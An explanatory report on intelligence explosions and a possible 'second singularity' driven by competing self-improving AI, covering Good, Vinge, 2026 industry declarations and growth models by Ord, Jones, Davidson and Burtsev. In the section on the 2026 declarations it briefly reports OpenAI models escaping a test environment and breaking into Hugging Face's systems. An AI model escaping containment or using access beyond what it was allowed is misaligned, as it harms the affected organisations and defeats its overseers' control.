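# Intelligence explosion and the idea of a second singularity driven by competing, self-improving AI agents

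## What is meant by an intelligence explosion and a second singularity

An intelligence explosion is a rapidly escalating rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) that occurs when AI systems improve AI. Building better AI takes intelligence, so an AI system that can do it can produce a successor that is even better at it, which creates a feedback loop. People who expect this loop to repeat many times think it will lead to superintelligence, which is an AI system or group of systems that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. An intelligence explosion is often called "the singularity", though that word has several meanings.

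A second singularity would be a further acceleration, after superintelligence already exists, caused by competition among independent, self-improving AI systems. "Independent" here means having separate resources and separate owners or goals, unlike a thousand copies of one system working for one company.

### Good, von Neumann and Vinge

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably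 follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good's argument depends mostly on a step he left unstated. His definition implies that the machine is better than people at design, but not that the process keeps going. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the repetition, in which one AI builds a second and the second builds a third, is only implicit in Good's text. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its human designers, it builds a successor 5% better than itself, and the gain halves again at every later step. Every machine improves on the one before, yet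 the series levels off about 21% above the human starting point. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, or steps that get shorter, and Good's argument doesn't establish either.

The word "singularity" has a different origin. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life gave the impression that humanity was nearing "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam summarized the conversation in one sentence, without quoting von Neumann directly, and did not mention intelligent machines.

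Von Neumann wrote about machines that build better machines in his separate work on self-reproducing automata. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his idea of a critical size. Machines below that size can only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build more complex ones, and the process "can become explosive". Von Neumann therefore had an idea close to Good's intelligence explosion well before Good did, though Ulam's sentence does not connect that idea with the word "singularity".

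In a 1983 essay quoted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a transition past which the world would go beyond human understanding. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a fuller account presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, names four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

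Vinge also gave a reason why the change would be fast, which Good had not done. Animals adapt to problems little faster than natural selection does, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running these trials even faster would leave humans as far behind as humans left the animals. The analogy is weakest for problems that require physical experiments, because faster thinking does not speed up crystal growth or shorten a drug trial.

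Vinge's essay also describes a world without a singularity. If nobody could automate the design work behind better hardware, computers would become very powerful and then stop improving, and the result would look like a golden age but also be an end of progress. Vinge also argued that laws against thinking machines would fail, because the economic, military and even artistic advantage of each advance is so large that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. The rivals in that argument are people and governments, whereas the second singularity requires rivalry between the machines themselves.

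### Three senses of one word

In Good's sense, an intelligence explosion is a runaway loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist, proposed a test for this by comparing the loop to a nuclear chain reaction. The process grows by itself if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and dies out if it triggers fewer than one, even if the first few rounds bring large gains.

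Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a horizon, a time beyond which prediction fails because beings smarter than humans shape events. In the strong version of this idea, nobody can foresee anything about the world after that time. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. To predict where it will move, a person has to play at its level. But a weak player who can't predict any of the moves can still predict who will win. People could likewise know a good deal about what results a superintelligence would get without knowing how it would get them.

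In the narrower mathematical sense, a singularity is a point at which a quantity in an equation goes to infinity. Steady exponential growth never reaches such a point, because each doubling takes as long as the last. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, and the quantity would pass every finite value by a particular date. Forethought's essay uses the word only in this sense, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. A model that includes such a point must stop describing the world before that date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that people now use "singularity" for any rapid rise to superintelligence, including rises whose equations contain no such point.

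Any one of the three senses can apply without the others. A runaway loop can be very fast without heading for infinity. A growth equation can head for infinity with no AI in it, as some models of long-run human population do. An ordinary glut of new technology could also make the future unpredictable. Arguments from one sense to another therefore need care, and they can conflict. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for instance, used smooth trends to date human-level AI to about 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence to about 2045. Yudkowsky objects to extending such trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. A runaway loop would make progress depart from the earlier trend, and an absolute limit on prediction would rule out projecting any trend beyond that point.

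### Grades of self-improvement

The loop works through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better system, which then does the same. Writers disagree about how much the AI must do before the term applies. Forethought's essay uses the broadest definition, which covers both systems that edit their own files and systems that build entirely new ones, whether humans still do almost all the work or AI does all of it. The definition also leaves the outcome open, so the loop may lead to runaway progress, merely multiply the speed of progress, or fizzle out.

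On this view, the lowest grade has existed for years. By 2016 researchers were using AI to find better methods for training neural networks, and by 2022 to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, the basic arithmetic of those networks. In both cases, people chose the problem, judged the answer and decided what to do with it. At higher grades, AI systems write much of the code for their successors and run experiments to improve them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described something similar in a 2025 essay as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy.

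Higher still on the scale is what the industry calls full recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from the summer of 2026, describes it as the point at which AI can repeatedly help to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. The report adds that the industry had not reached this point, because humans still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. At the top of the scale, AI does all of the research and development. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines what would follow, and uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for runaway progress that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods, without waiting for factories to make more chips.

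In 2015, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville proposed a different scale, which sorts systems by what gets better. The lowest level is self-modification alone, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code to avoid detection but becomes no more capable. In weak self-improvement, a system gets better at its task within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. In strong self-improvement, a system gets better at improving itself, so the next round starts with a better improver. Zhang and colleagues applied this scale to current systems and wrote in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong level.

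A high position on one of the two scales does not guarantee a high position on the other. An AI system could do all the work of tuning its successors and still meet diminishing returns, because it cannot change the method it works within. A human team with good AI tools could meanwhile improve the method itself. The share of research that AI does is fairly easy to measure, but whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next.

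### The second singularity

The phrase "second singularity" has no settled definition and no agreed source. The writer Calum Chace used a similar phrase to mean something else. *Two Singularities* (Chace, 2015) distinguishes the technological singularity, the arrival of superintelligence, from an "economic singularity", in which automation leaves most people unemployable and society needs a new kind of economy. Chace expected the economic singularity well before the technological one. In this report, both singularities involve machine ability, and the second comes after superintelligence.

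The idea of a second singularity does not fit every meaning of "singularity." If the word means a runaway loop of self-improvement, a second one makes sense, because the loop can stall for lack of computing power or data and then run again. If it means the date on which an equation goes to infinity, the equation describes nothing after that date, so a second singularity would require a new model. If it means a horizon that people cannot see past, they would have trouble telling the first acceleration from a later one that began beyond it. The runaway loop is therefore the most useful reading, and on that reading the idea consists of three claims that researchers can test separately.

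One claim is that AI could still improve substantially after reaching superintelligence. The definition of superintelligence sets a minimum, "far above the best humans", but no maximum. Genewein and colleagues characterise superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and place it partway along a continuum that ends with "Universal AI", a theoretical ideal. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a humanlike mind that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. If the first superintelligence were only a fast version of a human researcher, far more capable systems could still be possible. The claim would be wrong if practical limits prevented AI from improving much beyond the level that the first explosion reached.

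However, room to improve does not imply fast improvement. The claim of renewed acceleration is that the rate of improvement falls, or at least settles, and then rises again, without progress levelling off. A fast process in a finite world is usually expected to follow an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top, and Genewein and colleagues say that frictions typically slow growth long before any mathematical singularity. They also think that a series of transformative changes may describe the future better than a single step. Such a series could include a second burst, but changes in society could also come one after another while progress in AI stays steady or even slows. The philosopher David Chalmers and the economist Robin Hanson have both written about what growth would look like after such a transition.

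The remaining claim is that rivalry between AI systems causes the acceleration. Progress might well resume after superintelligence because a single owner built more computers, or because one system found a better design. The first two claims would then be true and this one false. To support the third claim, someone would have to show that several independent systems advance faster than one owner's copies would with the same total resources. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside greater scale, new designs and recursive improvement. But the members of a collective may all work for one owner, so progress by that route would provide little evidence about the effect of rivalry.

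Rivals may also no longer exist by then. Forethought's essay warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and one a few months behind it, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If the first explosion leaves a single system in command, that system has no one to compete with, so the claim about rivalry depends on how the first explosion ends as well as on the effects of competition.

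### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun or was near. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called 2026 the year of the singularity in a January post, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* dates three later statements. On 20 May Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity" and called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. On 22 July Musk wrote that "we are in the Singularity", and three days later Altman said much the same on a podcast. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the word and, according to Axios, prefers "the AI exponential".

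None of these speakers meant an equation that goes to infinity. Musk based his claim on AI's current abilities, writing that it is already superhuman at many things. This is closest to Vinge's sense, which centres on superhuman intelligence. Altman has used more than one sense. His "larval" remark of 2025 is about the self-improvement loop, while his statement that year that humanity was "past the event horizon" uses the black hole metaphor. VICE's *What Is 'The Singularity' and Should You Be Afraid?* reports that on another programme he spoke of the "eve of the singularity", which is hard to reconcile with already being in it. Hassabis placed the singularity in the future. His remark about agents rehearsing for it suggests the self-improvement loop, but it is too brief to be sure.

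The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, complained about this looseness in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, writing that as far as he knew none of the executives had defined the term. His own standard is a level of ability. He told Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that the singularity is usually supposed to lie a step beyond AI that can do anything a human expert can. He pointed to ten tasks as a test of that earlier stage, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. He also argued that people can still switch the systems off, but an AI industry could remain fully under human control while its products sped up their own development.

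Other critics judged the executives' claims by whether AI was already building better AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, since Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Yampolskiy said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Shivam reports both replies and one from James Barrat, a writer on AI risk who sided with Altman. Barrat cited an incident earlier that July in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The break-in is evidence about security and control, but it does not show AI building better AI.

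The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes an answer in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singularity" in two senses. The first is a threshold that people may be unable to tell they have crossed, just as someone falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon without noticing. The second is recursive self-improvement, about which he was more definite. He said AI shows the "first stirrings" of it but lacks the capacity to keep learning, and he compared working with AI to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

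Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney took that last point further in a reply that appears in DT Next's *AI hype*. They argue that a language model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and that any improvement takes a new training run that people start. This is a good objection to the idea of a single mind rewriting itself. It has less force against recursive self-improvement in the wide sense, where a model with fixed settings may still help build the next one. The question then is how much of the work in each training run the previous model did.

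Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the way ahead looks impossibly steep and the way behind looks flat, so feeling that one is at a critical moment proves nothing. This is exactly true of exponential growth, because the curve has the same shape at every point. A curve that reaches infinity in a finite time does have a special date, but to know they were on one, people would have to measure whether the growth rate itself was rising.

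The argument resumed in November, after the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced a proof, produced with the company's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk declared that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most seventeen-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. Both men's examples concern how capable AI is and across how many fields, and don't measure how much of each new AI system is the work of the one before it.

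## The mathematics of runaway self-improvement

Mathematical models of self-improvement concentrate on how much the present ability of AI systems adds to the speed of further progress. The simplest model is one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the ability of AI systems, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent r sets the strength of the feedback. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress. When r is 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast, and when r is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as fast. The table shows how A grows if it starts at 1 and k is 1, so it initially rises at a rate of 1 per year.

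| r | Time of first doubling | Time at which A passes 1,000 | Time at which A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | about 1,000 years | never |
| 0.5 | 10 months | about 61 years | never |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.1 | 8.0 months | 5 years | year 10 |
| 2 | 6 months | just under 1 year | year 1 |

At r = 0, ability has no effect on the speed of progress, so A rises in a straight line. At r = 0.5, A rises faster and faster, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last (7% at r = 1.1, 50% at r = 2), so A reaches infinity in a finite time. Toby Ord calls this singular growth in an essay for Forethought.

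The first doubling takes between six months and a year in every row, so it is hardly enough to tell the rows apart, even though A takes a thousand years to pass 1,000 in one row and less than a year in another.

The roboticist Hans Moravec came across the threshold at r = 1 by trial and error. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If that power grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. If knowledge improves each computer and also increases the number of computers, power grows as the square of knowledge, and knowledge becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec could not solve the cases in between until four years later. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) writes the exponent as (n+1)/n and finds that knowledge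 becomes infinite at time n. With an exponent of 1.01 this happens at year 100, and only an exponent of exactly 1 prevents it.

Chess provides an argument that r could be far below 1. According to a blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, exponential improvements in the inputs to chess programs have brought only linear improvements in their playing strength. If designing better machines is like chess, the speed of progress would depend on the logarithm of ability, and ability would grow only slightly faster than linearly. The argument depends heavily on how chess players measure strength.

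### AI as the research workforce

The growth equation does not explain why r should have any particular value. Economists usually derive it from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research advances technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The duplication penalty, λ, is at most 1. If it is 0.5, twice as many researchers working at once produce only 1.4 times the progress, because some repeat each other's work and all need coordinating. The harder-ideas penalty, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If it is 0.5, the same group of researchers achieves half the percentage growth once technology is four times as advanced.

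With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling. In Jones's account, technology could still grow exponentially because the human population, and with it the number of researchers, was growing exponentially.

AI changes this by making the research workforce a product of the research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model what happens when AI takes over research work. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. The amount of AI labour is then the amount of computing power multiplied by that efficiency, or L = CA. Putting CA in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

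dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the original growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth runs away when λ is greater than β. Doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation's solution reaches infinity after about 7.7 years. With the two values swapped, r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and growth never runs away. The actual values must be estimated from data on past research.

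Computing power appears only in the part of the equation that sets the pace. A company that doubles its supply of chips once speeds up its research but does not change r. If AI earns money that pays for ever more chips, C also grows with A, which adds a second feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns, which can happen even if λ does not exceed β.

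Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, generalise the threshold by adding up every path through which better algorithms speed up the search for further improvements. In the simple case, the direct path contributes 1 − β and the path through AI labour contributes λ, which again gives r. But they don't assume that the strength of each path stays constant, and they expect progress to come in temporary "growth spurts".

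One reason is that AI may improve some parts of the work and not others. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only the second. Even if AI reduced the second step's computation to zero, the total would fall by only half. Some components also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

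The model also leaves out improvements in intelligence itself. Because A measures efficiency, the amount of AI labour explodes even if the AI systems become no more intelligent. Ord treats this as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also research how to make AI more intelligent.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) identifies an assumption that works in the other direction, namely that λ is constant. This means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends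 on tools for dividing and recombining work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

Trammell finds that the standard result holds if these tools improve at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier advances, the explosion is slower. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely, but considers the usual evidence for its timing incomplete.

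### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth that is faster than exponential is also singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. He replaces A^r with an arbitrary function, so that dA/dt = f(A). When ability is rising at speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

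t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral converges, meaning that the times add up to a finite total, growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to be positive all the way up, since growth stops at any level where f(A) falls to zero.

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity in exactly one year. If f(A) = A, each tenfold increase takes 2.3 years, so A keeps growing but never reaches infinity.

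Ord's main example of growth between these two kinds is f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate is then log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But squaring A always takes about 0.7 years, whether it goes from 10 to 100 or from 10,000 to 100 million. Reaching infinity would require infinitely many squarings, so it would again take infinite time, and A is finite on every date. The solution is a double exponential, A₀^(e^t). Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

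Moravec had found this kind of growth in 2003 by solving almost the same equation, and he also found that merely squaring the logarithm restored the singularity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, also distinguish singular growth from very fast growth that does not reach infinity in finite time.

An equation with A log A could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises slightly as A grows, in proportion to log A, because they can use one another's results. But Ord points out that even a small loss from duplicated work or harder ideas would push growth out of this narrow zone. He says the zone would be little more than an interesting footnote if feedback were continuous.

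### Loops that take time

In a differential-equation model, every small gain in ability speeds up progress immediately. In practice, a company has to train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Listeners barely notice steps that short, but each cycle of AI improvement may take months or years.

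Suppose each round of self-improvement takes one year and adds f(A) to the AI's capability, A. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 2, it rises to 6 after the first year, then to 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the next three. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after six months, before the first one-year round ends. With rounds of fixed length, no function f can produce a singularity, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

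A singularity becomes possible again if the steps get shorter. Ord calls the duration of the nth trip around the loop its generation time, T_n, and proves a theorem about when growth is singular. It requires two things:

- The sum of all the generation times is finite, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition.
- The sum of all the gains in A is infinite, so that ability rises past every finite level.

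Both conditions are necessary, even when one is exceeded by a wide margin. Suppose the nth trip takes 1/n years, so the first takes a year, the second six months and the third four months. These times have no finite sum, so growth is not singular even if every trip multiplies A by 2^A. A starting value of 1 would still become a number with more than 600 digits within four trips, or about two years.

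Now suppose that the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The trips get shorter very slightly faster than before, and all of them together take about 101 years. The gains have no finite sum, so growth is singular. Yet the first million trips take more than 13 years and raise A by only about 14. The first process is far more alarming for anyone worried about the next few years, even though it never reaches infinity.

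Ord concludes that we should expect by default growth that is faster than exponential but not singular, which was a curiosity in the continuous equations. A singularity requires the time per trip around the self-improvement loop to shrink towards zero quickly enough, so larger gains per trip cannot produce one on their own.

Doubling time can hide this difference. If every generation takes a month and the gains are twofold, then fourfold, then sixteenfold, the doubling time falls from a month to two weeks to one week and continues towards zero. But the generation time is still a month, so the process has no singularity. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training of new models and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

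### Solomonoff's example with a minimum loop time

One simple way to shorten the loop is to let AI systems design the computers they run on. In Ord's version of an idea from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems take two years to double computing speed. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

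Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and would halve every two years once AI matched the human community of computer scientists. Money spent on machines enlarges the research community, which makes machines cheaper faster. In this model, any positive rate of spending leads to infinity, but the rate considerably affects the date.

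Solomonoff calculated that the infinity would come after 4.6 years if each year's spending could buy, at starting prices, a machine workforce equal to the human community. With a tenth of that spending, it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21.5. He did not believe in the infinity and took it as a sign that the equations were breaking down. But he thought a hundredfold increase within those 11 years was very likely.

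If each trip around the loop must take at least a month, growth eventually becomes exponential and speed never becomes infinite. In Ord's version of the example, the first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total, and make computing 32 times as fast. The sixth would have taken about three weeks without the minimum, but now takes a month. At month 48, when speed would otherwise have become infinite, it is only 64 times the starting level. From then on it doubles every month, which is a factor of 4,096 every year.

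A lower minimum does not prolong the acceleration much. If the minimum were one day instead of one month, growth would settle into a steady pace after ten doublings instead of five. That pace would be about thirty times as fast.

Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent may take only seconds to rewrite the software that surrounds it, but this loop improves only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so its gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Better ways of training a model take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Continued self-improvement might shorten all of these loops substantially, but each probably has some minimum length.

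### Four phases

Ord describes how an intelligence explosion could unfold if there is a minimum generation time and a maximum level of ability. At first, humans do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time shrinks and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate set by the speed of machines. Finally, ability approaches its maximum and levels off.

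In the example with a one-month floor, growth accelerates for only five doublings. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, about 15 more doublings would follow at one a month, so most of the rise would take a little over a year of steady exponential growth. Ord assumes that each trip around the loop multiplies ability by about the same factor. If that factor also grew, growth would remain faster than exponential after the loop reached its minimum length, but there would still be no singularity.

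The ceiling would also be hard to detect in advance. In the standard equation for S-shaped growth, the percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth when ability reaches 10% of its maximum, and by half when it reaches 50%.

Ord lists several possible ceilings, many far below any ultimate limit on intelligence. Silicon chips may fall well short of what physics allows, and even the best neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm. Training data lacks much of the information that some fields require. An explosion could also stall earlier because of the limitations of the AI that started it. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels, so a second acceleration could follow after the first levels off.

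Self-improvement could still be fast and dangerous. Ord notes that if AI research ran ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, even though the shape of the curve would not change.

### Singularities that come from the measure

So far A has stood for "ability", but there is no agreed way to measure ability. In chess, the usual measure is the Elo rating, which is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. On the basic measure, the ratio between two players gives the odds that one beats the other, so a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Ord argues that chess programs have therefore improved linearly on the Elo scale and exponentially on the basic one, and that both scales are reasonable.

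The argument from Princeton CITP depends partly on the choice of scale for measuring ability. On a scale where each extra point of the original ability doubles the score, the argument's nearly straight line becomes a curve that grows faster than exponentially. The threshold at r = 1 therefore has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a scale.

The threshold for singular growth is more robust, because it is the same whether growth is measured by a quantity or by its logarithm. If either goes to infinity by a certain date, so does the other. The Princeton scenario never reaches infinity on either scale.

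However, some scales can create a false singularity. Suppose that the share of tasks an AI system gets wrong falls from 4% to 3%, 2%, 1% and then zero in successive years. The average number of tasks per mistake rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, and then becomes infinite, although the system has only reached perfect reliability on those tasks. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates and not from anything in nature.

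He gives the same warning about the time horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It estimates the longest task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human would need. A system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks like those in METR's test at any length, but it might still be unable to invent new ideas or learn from as few examples as a person does. Unlimited effective compute could also leave gaps in a system's abilities, particularly in fields where the quality of an answer can't be checked automatically.

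### The criticality condition

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a formula that resembles Yudkowsky's chain-reaction test. It gives a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people that each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χa/σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The share of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment is χ, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. When R is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, their effects fade. If a is 3, half of the gain survives and σ is 2, then R is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. If 80% of the gain survived instead, R would rise to 1.2 even if the AI were no better at research.

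Without a delay in the feedback, this condition agrees with the one from Jones's model. If capability is measured as the logarithm of A, the gain that survives is λ and the rate of hardening is β, so R is λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. In both models, extra spending speeds up research without affecting the threshold. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a closely related condition.

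Burtsev also agrees with Ord that the length of the loop limits the speed of an explosion. Each cycle can multiply a small improvement by at most R. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement grows by at most 125% a year, however much a company spends. Burtsev likewise expects runaway periods to end. As AI nears the limit of a particular approach, σ rises and R falls below 1, though a scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another runaway period.

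For Burtsev, the duration of the loop affects only the speed of amplification, and R can be above 1 with a loop of any fixed length. Ord holds that singular growth is impossible unless the loop keeps shortening towards zero. These claims are compatible because Burtsev's threshold marks the point where improvements start to amplify each other, which may never lead to infinite growth.

R describes the present state of AI research, so measurements over a few development cycles could in principle show whether it exceeds 1. Singular growth depends on the whole future path, and Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. For example, ability would stay finite on every date if its monthly growth rate kept rising from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, even though the first few months would look like the start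 of a singularity. R is therefore the better guide to whether self-improvement is running away now, while the eventual size of an explosion depends on how short the loop can get and how high the ceiling is. The value of R still depends on the scale, as r does, and Burtsev uses the logarithm of the cost of completing a set of tasks.

Burtsev's simulations show that progress can speed up a great deal without crossing the threshold. With no feedback, human-level AI takes 24 years and superintelligence takes 96. With weak feedback, R stays below 1 throughout, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner. With stronger feedback, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches human level, but superintelligence still arrives after about 25 years. In the most extreme case, human-level AI takes 4.5 years and superintelligence follows less than six months later. Burtsev chose the feedback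 strengths to illustrate these patterns, since nobody has measured a or σ directly.

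## Estimates of how strongly AI research feeds on itself

In the simplest model of automated research, growth runs away if λ, which reflects duplicated work, exceeds β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find. Nobody can yet observe fully automated research, so economists and AI researchers estimate indirectly how strongly AI research feeds on itself. Some use the history of software, and others measure how much current AI systems help the people who build them. Most of the historical estimates are above the threshold for runaway growth, while the estimates based on current systems are below it.

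### Returns to software research

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the historical method to estimate how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If the number is 1, every doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before. A workforce of AI systems that doubles along with the software can just keep up, so efficiency grows exponentially. If the number is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work required, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

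Eth and Davidson call this number r. It equals λ/β and is different from the growth exponent r in dA/dt = kA^r. In Jones's equation, technology grows at a percentage rate of δL^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers, so dividing technology's growth rate by that of the number of researchers gives λ/β, even if nobody knows λ or β separately.

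Their most relevant figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, which studied image-recognition programs. The computing power needed to train such a program to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Its central estimate of the ratio is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4.

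A much rougher estimate covers algorithms of all kinds. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient a year on very large problems, while the numbers of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. That gives a ratio of 4, which Eth and Davidson advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

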